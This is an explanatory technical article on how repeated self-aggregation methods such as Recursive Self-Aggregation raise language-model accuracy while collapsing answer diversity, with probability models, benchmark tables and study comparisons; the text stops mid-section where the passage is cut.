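# Diversity collapse when a language model repeatedly recombines its own answers

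## Repeated self-aggregation and the best-of-N limit

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and on hard questions it often does. Researchers use this variation by sampling dozens or hundreds of answers and trying to get one good answer from them. This is one form of test-time scaling, the practice of spending more computation on answering a question rather than on training the model.

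In self-aggregation, a language model reads several of its own earlier answers and writes a new one instead of just choosing among them. Repeating this across a collection of answers for several rounds usually raises average accuracy substantially, but it also tends to narrow the collection to a few kinds of answer. This narrowing, called diversity collapse, can eliminate a correct answer that only a few attempts had reached, and any later choice is limited to the answers that remain.

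A candidate is one complete answer to a question, including the reasoning. The pool is the current set of N candidates, which many papers call the "population". A group is the set of K candidates that the model reads together when it writes a new one. In each round, the model writes N new candidates, one from each of N groups.

### One question, 128 answers

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the same Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) problem 128 times. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three given equations. The equations allow two products, 576 and 1/576, so the correct answer is 1/576. Of the 128 candidates, 45 gave that answer. Another 67 gave 576 because they assumed that all three numbers exceed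 1, which the problem does not require.

A candidate drawn at random from this pool is correct with probability 45/128, or about 35%. This is the question's pass@1, and a benchmark's pass@1 is the average over all its questions. Pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct, so this question counts in full towards pass@128. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, gets the question wrong because 67 candidates give the same wrong answer and only 45 give the correct one.

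Pass@k takes some care to estimate. Drawing exactly k candidates per question and checking whether any is right gives a noisy number. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, drew a larger sample of n candidates per question (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed what is now the standard estimator:

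$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick k wrong candidates, divided by the number of ways to pick any k. With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which contain only wrong candidates, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. For the HMMT problem, a random set of four of the 128 candidates contains at least one correct candidate with probability 1 − C(83,4)/C(128,4), or about 0.83.

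The formula is unbiased because every subset of k candidates is itself a fair draw of k answers, and the estimator averages over all such subsets. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler method of estimating the success rate as c/n and plugging it into 1 − (1 − p)^k is biased. In the small example, it gives 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44, which is too low. Because (1 − p)^k bends upwards, random errors in the estimate of p increase the average of that term and so make the estimated chance of success too low on average.

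Best-of-N means picking one of the N candidates with some scoring rule. The rule might be a vote, a reward model (a second network with training in predicting how good an answer is), the model's opinion of its own work, or a coin toss. Whatever it is, it has a ceiling. Let yᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 otherwise, and let s be the candidate that the rule picks. Then for every question

$$y_s \le \max(y_1, \ldots, y_N)$$

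and averaging both sides over questions gives accuracy on the left and pass@N on the right. If the pool holds no correct candidate, every rule fails. If it holds one, a perfect rule finds it and a real one may not. Chen and colleagues accordingly read pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the test results in advance and picks the best of k.

Real scoring rules can fall far short of the oracle. In the same 2021 paper, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples was right on 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5%, which closed about a sixth of the gap between one sample and the oracle. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) later used many more samples and found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample keeps rising over four orders of magnitude in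 the number of samples. Accuracy with majority voting or reward models levels off beyond several hundred samples. Where software can check the answer, as with code that has tests, extra samples directly improve results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% with a single sample and 56% with 250.

Models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@N. A model that gets every question in a set right half the time and a model that always gets the same half of the questions right both have a pass@1 of 50%. Their pass@4, however, is about 94% for the first and 50% for the second. As a pool of answers loses diversity, it moves from the first case towards the second. If this loss mostly favours correct answers, average accuracy rises even as the highest accuracy that later selection could reach falls.

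### The gap in current models

A selector can still improve results on hard agentic work, where the model operates a computer over many steps. It would have nothing left to do if the model nearly always succeeded, but current models have not reached that point. Buvanesh and colleagues compute the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks. The gap is 13.0 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

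The 13- and 21-point gaps may partly reflect noise in the test rather than real variation in the model's work. According to the release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents now have a flat limit of eight hours per task, which frontier models rarely or never hit, so timeouts explain little of the gap. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and runs that exceed the output length limit. Some of the gap may therefore come from attempts that a model declined or could not finish, rather than from wrong reasoning. The maintainers also dropped two tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. Those tasks had no gap, so removing them raises the average gap, but probably not by much.

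OpenAI also published GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the core logic of a compiled program without its source code. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four tries. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 55.9% and 68.7%. The gains are similar, at about 11 and 13 points, but a perfect selector over four attempts would remove nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol would still fail almost a third of the tasks. Solving those would require better candidates.

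### Recursive Self-Aggregation, step by step

A selector doesn't change or combine the candidates, so it wastes useful work in the ones it rejects. A candidate with a wrong final answer may contain a correct and useful step, and two flawed candidates may have errors in different places. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), which has become the reference point for repeated recombination. RSA needs one model and three parameters: the pool size N, the group size K and the number of steps T.

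1. Sample N candidates from the question alone. They make up the first pool.
2. Draw N groups from the pool, each consisting of K different candidates chosen uniformly at random. The groups may overlap.
3. For each group, give the model the question and the K candidates, with an instruction to produce an improved solution. Each group yields one new candidate.
4. Discard the old pool and put the N new candidates in its place. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out.
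5. Pick one candidate from the final pool at random, or take the majority answer.

In symbols, if x is the question and Sᵢ the i-th group at step t, the new candidate is a draw from the same model with a longer prompt:

$$\tau_i^{(t+1)} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid S_i^{(t)}, x)$$

Because step 4 carries no candidates over to the next round, an answer stays in the pool only if the model writes it out again after reading a group. The main risk is that the model reads an answer and doesn't reproduce it. With N = 16 and K = 4, each candidate appears in four groups on average and has only about a 1% chance of appearing in none.

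Venkatraman and colleagues took the idea for RSA from evolutionary algorithms, which combine pairs of solutions and keep the fitter offspring. RSA also combines solutions, but no step assigns them a score. Any selection happens inside the model, as it relies on some parts of the group more than others. The researchers suggest adding an explicit filter as future work.

Their worked example illustrates successful recombination. The question asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! (362,880) that end in the digit 1. All four candidates in the group included the fact that a multiple of 5 cannot end in 1. Only the fourth also included the fact that an even number cannot, which leaves products of 3s and 7s and makes the search much shorter. The new candidate combined that observation with a formula for the prime factorization that appeared only in the second candidate, and laid out the remaining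 cases in a table, which none of the four had used. The divisors are 1, 21 and 81, and their sum is 103.

The step count in the pseudo-code includes the first pool, while the count in the results includes only aggregations. "T = 10" can therefore mean nine or ten rounds of aggregation, though the difference does not affect the conclusions here.

Repeated self-aggregation doesn't change the model's weights, so diversity collapse in a pool of answers is different from the degradation of models trained on their own outputs.

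### Relatives of the method

Many earlier and concurrent methods are special cases of RSA, or close to it. Comparing them by pool size and group size makes it easier to see where diversity can increase or decrease.

Setting N = 1 and K = 1 gives self-refinement, in which the model repeatedly revises a single answer. With no other answers to draw on, the model can only correct a bad revision by revising again. At the opposite extreme, majority voting samples a large pool of answers and never rewrites them, so it keeps all the initial variety but can only count final answers.

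One-step aggregation sits between them. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt and asks the same model for an improved solution. This method matched or beat voting on tasks with checkable answers. It also works on open-ended tasks, where voting is impossible because no two responses match. Prompt length limits this method. In the RSA experiments, increasing the group size beyond about four full solutions brought little further gain, possibly because the model could not attend to so much text at once. Drawing small random groups from a larger pool gets around this limit. Over several rounds, information from all N candidates can reach a given answer, although no single call reads more than K of them.

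*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers. Each model reads all the previous layer's outputs, so K equals N, and one model writes the final answer. The default version used six open models in three layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a system's responses with a reference model's, it scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. The agents can also all be copies of one model, which makes the method very close to RSA. In *From Drafts to Answers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their method as Mixture-of-Agents with only one agent, but they first train the model to merge drafts, using merged answers that a stronger model wrote.

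Whether each call reads the whole pool (K = N) or only part of it (K < N) probably matters. When every call reads the whole pool, the new candidates all come from the same material and are likely to be similar, since only sampling noise separates them. RSA instead generates each new candidate from a different small subset. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that this preserves variety, and that doing so is critical when a single model generates all the candidates.

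Parallel-Distill-Refine, from *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), handles the prompt-length problem with a summary. In each round the model writes several drafts in parallel, then distils them into one text of bounded length that notes agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open subgoals. The next round's drafts all start from that summary, and the last round produces a single answer. With one draft per round and no summary, the scheme reduces to sequential refinement. At an equal budget of sequential tokens, Parallel-Distill-Refine beat single-pass reasoning by up to 11 points on AIME 2024 and 9 points on AIME 2025, two editions of an American mathematics competition. However, a draft that the summary leaves out is lost to every later candidate. To delay premature consensus, one variant builds a separate small workspace for each new draft from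 k randomly chosen solutions, which makes it essentially the same as RSA.

| Method | Candidates per round | What the model reads when it writes | Rounds of rewriting | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | N | The question only | None | Most common answer |
| Self-refinement | 1 | Its one previous answer | Several | Last revision |
| One-step aggregation | N, all in one group | All N candidates | 1 | The new answer |
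| Mixture-of-Agents (default) | 6, from different models | All 6 outputs of the previous layer | 2 | One model's synthesis |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | Varies by round | One shared summary | A few | Single last draft |
| RSA (usual settings) | 16 | A random 4 of the 16 | About 10 | Random pick or vote |

### Why people use it

Venkatraman and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter model. They set N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, and picked the final answer at random rather than by vote, so the RSA scores below are the pass@1 of the last pool. AIME-25 and HMMT-25 test competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, Reasoning Gym uses generated puzzles, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. All figures are percentages.

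| Benchmark | One sample | Self-refinement | One-step aggregation | Majority voting | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | 43.9 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT-25 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.9 | n/a | 56.7 |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition and ARC | 42.3 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

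RSA's gains over a single sample are large, nearly 30 points on AIME-25. Majority voting is the fair comparison because it used the same number of generations as RSA, 160 per question, while self-refinement used ten and one-step aggregation five. RSA's lead over voting on AIME-25 is 4.9 points, or about one and a half of the 30 problems. Its lead on HMMT-25 is 12.6 points, nearly four problems out of 30, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Voting also used less compute than the equal number of generations suggests, because every aggregation call must process four earlier solutions as input.

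The exception is SuperGPQA, where voting scores 0.8 points higher in a single run on 1,000 questions. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting. Voting doesn't work for programs because two correct ones rarely match character for character, and they report no voting score for LiveCodeBench. The 7-point gain on LiveCodeBench is perhaps the best practical argument for the method, since voting, the simplest alternative, can't be used there.

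Bigger models benefit too. With Gemini 3 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, the same settings raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. That beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, at about a tenth of the cost, even though the groups contained answers with only summaries of the reasoning, because Google does not expose the model's full reasoning.

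The effect of group size, K, shows that the gain comes from combining candidates and not merely from trying again. In the Qwen experiments, performance improved most between K = 1, where each new candidate revises a single old one, and K = 2. Returns diminished on most tasks beyond K = 3.

### An aggregator is not a selector

The proof that no selector can beat pass@N applies only when the final answer is one of the N candidates. An aggregator writes a new answer that may match none of them, so the proof does not cover aggregators.

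*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) measures how much room this leaves, again with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and groups of four. Farmanfarmaian assembled 472 groups, each with a known number of correct candidates, from AIME and HMMT problems. He ran one round of aggregation and compared the result with voting and with the same model solving the problem without seeing any candidates.

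| Correct candidates in the group of four | Perfect selector | Majority voting | Aggregation | Fresh solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 100% | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 100% | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When no candidate is correct, every selector scores zero, but the aggregator still reached 15.5%, so the best-of-N limit does not strictly bind it. However, the same model reached 27.7% when it solved the problems without being shown the wrong candidates. This suggests that the aggregator's successes in these cases come more from solving the problem anew than from using the failed attempts. Recombining wrong candidates into a correct answer is possible in principle. In an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each supplied by a different wrong candidate, aggregation succeeded 76.7% of the time and a fresh solve never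 did. It is unknown how often ordinary problems can be divided this way.

Aggregation looks most promising in the row with a single correct candidate. Voting almost always failed there, while the aggregator found the right answer in two cases out of three, although its advantage over a fresh solve was not significant under the study's test. With two or more correct candidates, voting did slightly better than aggregation, but that difference could be chance. These results come from one small model, a single round, and candidates cut off at their first stated answer, so they are at best a rough guide to a full run of RSA.

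In full runs so far, best-of-N has behaved like a limit. Venkatraman and colleagues found that pass@1 climbs towards the pool's pass@N over successive rounds, and they treat pass@N as an upper bound on performance. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that in repeated aggregation with two Qwen3-4B models, pass@1 never exceeded the first round's pass@4. Pass@N can also change during a run, and on some tasks it falls while pass@1 rises.

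## How recombination drops answers from the pool

RSA replaces its whole pool every round, so a correct answer that appears in only a few candidates is always at risk of being lost. A simple probability model can roughly illustrate the size of that risk. The model classifies candidates only as correct or wrong, but it separates the effect of chance from that of a bias towards popular answers, and it uses only a few numbers, which researchers can measure.

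Suppose that x of the N candidates in the pool are correct. RSA draws a random group of K candidates, j of which are correct. The language model, in its role as aggregator, then writes a correct new candidate with probability g(j). Averaging over all possible groups gives the chance that any one new candidate is correct:

$$q(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{K} \frac{\binom{x}{j}\binom{N-x}{K-j}}{\binom{N}{K}}\, g(j)$$

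The hypergeometric distribution gives the fraction of groups with exactly j correct members. Since RSA draws its N groups independently, the number of correct candidates in the next pool follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability q(x). This new count replaces x, and the calculation repeats. The aggregator affects the calculation only through the K + 1 values g(0) to g(K).

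### Losing answers by chance

If an aggregator cannot tell good candidates from bad ones and copies a random member of its group, then g(j) = j/K. A random member of a random group is just a random member of the pool, so q(x) = x/N for every group size. This is the Wright-Fisher model of random drift from population genetics, in which each generation is made up of random copies of the previous one. Linguists use the model too. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) applies it to competing forms in a language, and treats drift as the case where a form's expected share in the next generation equals its current share.

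The pool loses diversity even though the expected share of correct candidates stays the same. In a pool of N, two new candidates copy the same parent with probability 1/N, and then they agree. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as any two members of the old pool. So the chance that two candidates differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. After nine rounds, it averages 56% of its starting value in a pool of 16 and 93% in a pool of 128.

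Rare answers disappear faster than this average suggests. In a pool of 16, an answer that appears only once has a 36% chance of disappearing in the next round, and after nine rounds it is gone in about four runs out of five. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies the same calculation to models that learn from text written by earlier models. A form with share p is missing from a batch of M samples with probability (1 − p)^M, and once missing, it never returns if the new text fully replaces the old. Answers in a pool are lost in the same order, rarest first.

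If the aggregator favours no answer over another, drift eventually leaves only one answer in the pool. The chance that this answer is correct equals the correct answer's starting share. Expected pass@1 therefore ends at its starting value, while pass@N falls to the same level.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved something close to this for multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In their model, each agent holds a positive weight for each possible answer, picks answers with probabilities based on those weights, and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a neighbour gives it. It follows that an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays constant from round to round (a property called a martingale). With five Qwen2.5-7B agents on seven benchmarks, a vote over the first answers averaged 76.9%.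 Debate followed by a vote averaged at most 73.8%, after two rounds, and the same version fell to 70.5% after five. RSA should lose answers faster than this theory implies for debate, because a debating agent's weights never shrink, so no answer's probability ever reaches zero, while RSA has no memory beyond the current pool.

Real systems are not always this neutral. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports debates that depart from the martingale, with larger gains where the first proposals left more correct answers to recover. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the neutral result alongside a theorem from Hu and colleagues, under which a pool with one good response has strictly higher expected correctness in the next round than a pool with none. The two theorems are compatible. In the notation used here, the second only requires g(1) to exceed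 g(0), and a correct answer can still die out when that condition holds.

### A single correct candidate

Suppose that only one candidate is correct, and that the aggregator never finds the answer unaided, so g(0) = 0. The correct candidate lands in a given group with probability K/N, and the aggregator passes its answer on with probability g(1). Over N groups that makes

$$N \cdot \frac{K}{N} \cdot g(1) = K\,g(1)$$

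correct successors on average. The pool size cancels. The answer tends to spread only if g(1) exceeds 1/K, which means that the aggregator has to do better than a random pick from the group. For groups of four the threshold is 25%.

Clearing the threshold doesn't make the answer safe, because the number of successors varies. The chance of having none at all is (1 − K·g(1)/N)^N. For N = 16 and K = 4 this gives:

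| g(1) | Average number of correct successors | Chance that the answer vanishes in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

When g(0) = 0, the loss is permanent, so a pool left with only wrong answers stays that way. Most of the risk comes early. At g(1) = 0.5, if the successors keep multiplying independently at the same rate, the total risk of loss over all later rounds is just under one in five, and about two thirds of that risk falls in the first round. Once four or five candidates share an answer, it is fairly unlikely to be lost by chance.

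Larger groups lower the threshold, since each candidate gets into more of them. But a lone correct candidate competes with seven wrong ones in a group of eight, compared with three in a group of four. Farmanfarmaian used groups of four to compare aggregation with a fresh solve, and also tried other group sizes on AIME 2025. Reading a group with one correct candidate beat solving the problem afresh by 25 points with groups of two, 20 points with groups of four and 7 points with groups of eight. None of these differences was significant, and the groups came from partly different problems, so this is weak evidence for the expected decline with group size.

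### Following the majority

Suppose the aggregator instead counts final answers, returns the more common one and splits ties evenly. For groups of four with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 correct candidates, g is then 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1. A lone correct candidate in the pool always disappears in one round, and larger minorities take longer to disappear.

In a pool with 11 correct candidates out of 16, 330 of the 1,820 possible groups of four contain four correct candidates, 825 contain three and 550 contain two. Counting half of the groups with two, the chance that a new candidate is correct is (330 + 825 + 275)/1,820, or 0.79, up from 11/16 (0.69). By symmetry, if only 5 of the 16 are correct, the chance falls from 0.31 to 0.21.

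Suppose three such questions start with 11, 11 and 5 correct candidates. Pass@1 is then 27/48, or 0.56, and pass@16 is 1, because every pool contains a correct answer. After one round, pass@1 rises to about 0.60. If each pool then settles on its majority, both measures end at about 0.67. Average accuracy improves steadily, but the third question's pool no longer contains a correct answer for any selector to choose. The improvement is also worth little here, because a simple vote over each initial pool would have got two of the three questions right without any aggregation.

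Larger groups eliminate minority answers faster. With groups of eight, the majority answer's share of the first pool would rise from 0.69 to 0.92 in one round. With groups of 16, every group would have the same majority, so the minority would disappear immediately. Venkatraman and colleagues note that a pool that is large relative to the group keeps its variety longer, but good reasoning needs more rounds to spread through it.

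Groups of two are a useful test of how far counting explains the gains. Two candidates either agree or tie, so a majority-follower with K = 2 does no better than the random copier, and its average accuracy should not change. Yet in the RSA experiments, the largest improvement came from going from one candidate to two. That improvement must come from something other than counting, either some judgement of the candidates' content or a fresh attempt at the problem.

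### What real aggregators do with mixed groups

Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *Squeeze Evolve*, sorted groups of four candidate answers by how many were correct and recorded how often the aggregated answer was correct. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 0% when no candidate was correct and 100% when all four were. On HMMT 2025, the two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored 3–9% and 99% in the same two cases. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of correct candidates. The larger model did better when one, two or three candidates were correct, but had hardly any advantage when none or all were. Aggregation therefore seldom changes the outcome when the candidates are all right or all wrong, and the aggregator's skill matters mainly when the group is mixed.

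Whether a rare answer survives depends on g(1), and the evidence on g(1) is more encouraging than the majority-following case. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to merge four of its own answers. When only one of the four was correct, the merged answer was correct 60.2% of the time. Voting on the same groups was correct 18.8% of the time, presumably when all four answers differed and the tie broke the right way. When none of the four was correct, the trained model still produced a correct answer 5.9% of the time.

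With an input of 0.60, or the 0.67 that Farmanfarmaian measured for an untrained model, the formula gives a lone correct candidate an average of 2.4 to 2.7 successors and a 5–7% risk of vanishing in the first round. With voting's 0.188, the candidate would average 0.75 successors and have a 46% risk of vanishing in that round.

Not every model aggregates this well. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model of Wang and colleagues averaged 39.4% on five mathematics benchmarks whether it merged four answers or voted on them. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that merged eight answers. Before training, merging scored about a point below voting on AIME 2025 and about a point above it on HMMT 2025, and it clearly beat voting only after training. Without training, then, merging was about as accurate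 as voting in both small models, though this doesn't prove that they merge by counting answers.

How well a model merges answers seems to depend more on its size than on its ability at the task. Wang and colleagues tested models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the advantage of merging over voting became noticeably larger from about 14 billion, and had little to do with how well the model solved problems alone. Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, merging did 0.8 points worse than voting for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54.4% of AIME 2024 by itself, but 3.1 points better for a 32-billion-parameter model that solved only 18.6%. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will preserve a correct minority answer.

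### When every candidate is wrong

If g(0) were zero on every question, an all-wrong pool could never recover a correct answer. The aggregator that Farmanfarmaian tested sometimes did recover one, but 12 points less often than the same model answered correctly with no candidates to read. That gap rests on only about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and it narrowly passed the corrected significance test. The gap appeared again, at 16 points, in a second run that used a stricter method to extract the final answer.

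One likely reason is that the model writes much less when it is given solutions to read. After reading four wrong solutions, it wrote 1,737 tokens on average, compared with 8,310 when it started from the problem alone. Another likely reason is that it copies the answers it is given. When the aggregator was wrong, its answer matched one of the four it was given 84.5% of the time on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT.

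Farmanfarmaian tried to separate these causes. In one test, he replaced the stated final answers with different wrong ones and left the reasoning untouched. The model then gave the planted answers about 7 percentage points more often, so displayed answers do influence its output. Hiding the final answers produced no measurable gain in accuracy, perhaps because the same numbers usually remained in the reasoning. In another test, he filled the group with solutions to different problems. In the second run, accuracy fell to 12.7%, compared with 17.3% with relevant wrong candidates and 29.1% with none. More than half of the wrong outputs in this test repeated an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

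A long prompt full of finished solutions seems to make the model pick an answer and tidy it up instead of working the problem out. The model copies irrelevant answers too, which suggests that persuasive wrong arguments are not the main cause. Farmanfarmaian leaves the cause open, and prompt length alone may explain part of it.

Maheswaran and colleagues measured a 0% recovery rate for all-wrong groups on AIME 2025, while Farmanfarmaian measured 22% for the AIME part of his sample. The models differ, but the choice of questions probably matters more. Farmanfarmaian built all-wrong groups on purpose, including for problems that the model often solves. He then split the AIME problems by whether any of 24 independent samples had been correct. On problems with at least one correct sample, the aggregator recovered in 33% of the all-wrong groups, compared with 53% for a fresh solve. On problems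 with no correct samples, it recovered in none of the 36 groups. An all-wrong pool therefore tends to stay wrong on some questions but can recover on others. It does the most harm where correct answers were rare from the start, which is also where a large pool could have helped most.

### Amplifying a correct minority

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, make the strongest case that aggregation can rescue minority answers. Their method samples 25 proposals for a question, then makes 25 "reviewer" calls, each prompting the model to compare the proposals, find the steps where they disagree, and consider whether a minority proposal contains a correction the others missed.

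With GPT-OSS-120B in both roles, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 74.3% for the proposals to 88.1% for the reviews. More than half of the attempts were correct on 27 of the 30 problems, up from 23. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model from Meta, went from 36.4% to 73.7% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

Wen and colleagues found a more striking result when they combined proposals from GPT-OSS-120B and three much weaker models as if each had contributed equally. On AIME 2024, only about 23% of the proposals in such a mixed pool would be correct. Yet the four models scored between 62.4% and 84.0% when each reviewed this pool. Under the two-answer formula, a model that followed the majority would have eliminated most of these correct answers.

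Some apparent rescues of minority answers may only be recognition of the most common answer. As a stand-in for majority voting, Wen and colleagues count a problem as won only if more than half of the attempts are correct. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and weak models tend to scatter their errors, so a correct answer with a quarter of the proposals can easily be the most common one. In that case, ordinary voting would find it too.

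Mixing also lowered the scores of the strongest model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.1% on AIME 2024 when it reviewed its own proposals and 84.0% when it reviewed the mixed pool. On AIME 2025 its score fell from 87.2% to 80.1%. Wen and colleagues say that wrong proposals from weaker models can "pollute" a stronger model's judgement. The loss is modest, since both mixed-pool scores remain well above the model's unaided 74%, but it means that g depends on which models wrote the wrong candidates as well as on how many there are.

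They also ran the reviews in rounds of eight calls, feeding each round's output into the next until all eight agreed. Accuracy reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 and 92.0% on AIME 2025. Over ten runs per problem, nearly every problem came out right every time or wrong every time. Drift alone would give more mixed results, because a pool split evenly between two answers would end on either with equal probability. Here the question, and perhaps the starting pool, decided the outcome, and luck during the later rounds hardly mattered. However, because the process stops once all eight calls agree, it can't correct an error they all share.

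One worked example shows a correct answer that appears to drop out and then come back. The problem asks in how many ways one can place white and black chips on a 5×5 grid so that every row and every column has a single colour and no further chip fits. The answer is 902. In this run, with four reviewers, the answers developed as follows:

| Round | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 |
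|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 13,806 | 1,024 | 122 |
| 2 | 902 | 1,024 | 902 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 902 | 902 | 902 | 902 |

The popular answer, 1,024, counts every way to colour five rows and five columns, including those where a colour appears among the rows but not among the columns. Rows of that colour would stay empty, leaving room for another chip. Two reviewers noticed this in the second round, and the other two followed.

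At least one of the original proposals seems to have had the right answer, 902, although Wen and colleagues present this as recovery from a pool with only wrong answers. In their transcripts, Reviewer 1 dismisses 902 in the first round, in a list of "other proposed counts", and all four reviewers seem to have passed over it. It may have come back through the solution that ended in 13,806, which correctly computes 902 as an intermediate step and then combines it with other cases that don't belong there.

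### Where the formula breaks down

The measured values of g are averages over many questions, and using them in the formula gives a badly wrong prediction. The table shows results for three kinds of aggregator with a pool of 16 and groups of four. The last column uses Farmanfarmaian's measured values (15.5% with no correct candidate, 67.2% with one, 88.7% with two or more).

| Correct candidates now | Expected share next round: random copying | Majority-following | Measured averages |
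|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

According to the last column, every pool on every question should reach nearly 90% correct within a few rounds, even if it starts with no correct answers. In the actual RSA runs, the same 4-billion-parameter model ended at 73.2% on AIME 2025 and 47.6% on HMMT 2025. Differences in difficulty between questions could explain the gap. The 24 samples that Farmanfarmaian drew per problem included no correct answer for 9 of the 30 AIME problems and 15 of the 30 HMMT problems. On most of those problems g(0) is probably close to zero, while on easier questions it is high enough to bring correct answers back in a single round, so no single set of g values can describe both kinds.

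Errors are also far from independent. When Farmanfarmaian's model solved a problem afresh and got it wrong, its answer matched one of the four wrong candidates, which it had never seen, 37% of the time on AIME and 51% on HMMT. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so they would agree by chance well under 1% of the time. The model tends to repeat the same mistakes. In the HMMT problem about the smallest product, for example, 67 of 128 candidates made the same assumption. The formula counts all wrong answers together, so it gives the same result whether 11 wrong candidates agree with one another or give 11 different answers. The difference may affect an aggregator that looks for consensus, because 5 correct candidates would be outnumbered in the first case but would be the largest group in the second.

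Correct candidates also vary, and a clear derivation is probably easier to recognise than a lucky guess. Each candidate appears in about four groups per round, and one that is hard to follow is likely to fail in all of them. The true risk of losing a lone correct answer is therefore higher than the binomial calculation gives for the same average g(1).

Finally, counting correct answers misses the useful parts of wrong ones. The formula counts the 13,806 solution as a failure, although it contained the answer. The RSA example with the divisors of 9! also combined pieces of different candidates. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of getting a correct answer from a pool that is all wrong but still varied. A pool can also lose useful steps before it loses its last correct answer. When the candidates converge on one wrong solution, the alternative steps that the aggregator could have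 used to rebuild the right one disappear, and neither pass@1 nor pass@N measures this loss.

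## What happens to diversity and pass@N over the rounds

Researchers often track a pool's diversity as well as pass@N, because pass@N doesn't show the loss of useful steps. Diversity has several definitions, which can lead to quite different conclusions about the same run.

### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure is the number of different final answers. Maheswaran and colleagues use it for groups of candidates on abstract puzzles, where a group g scores

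$$D(g) = |\{\text{answer}(\tau) : \tau \in g\}|$$

This needs no second model, but it ignores how many candidates have each answer, and it treats two different derivations of the same number as identical. Like voting, it doesn't work for programs.

Embedding distance compares whole candidates instead. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The diversity of a pool is then the average over all pairs of candidates:

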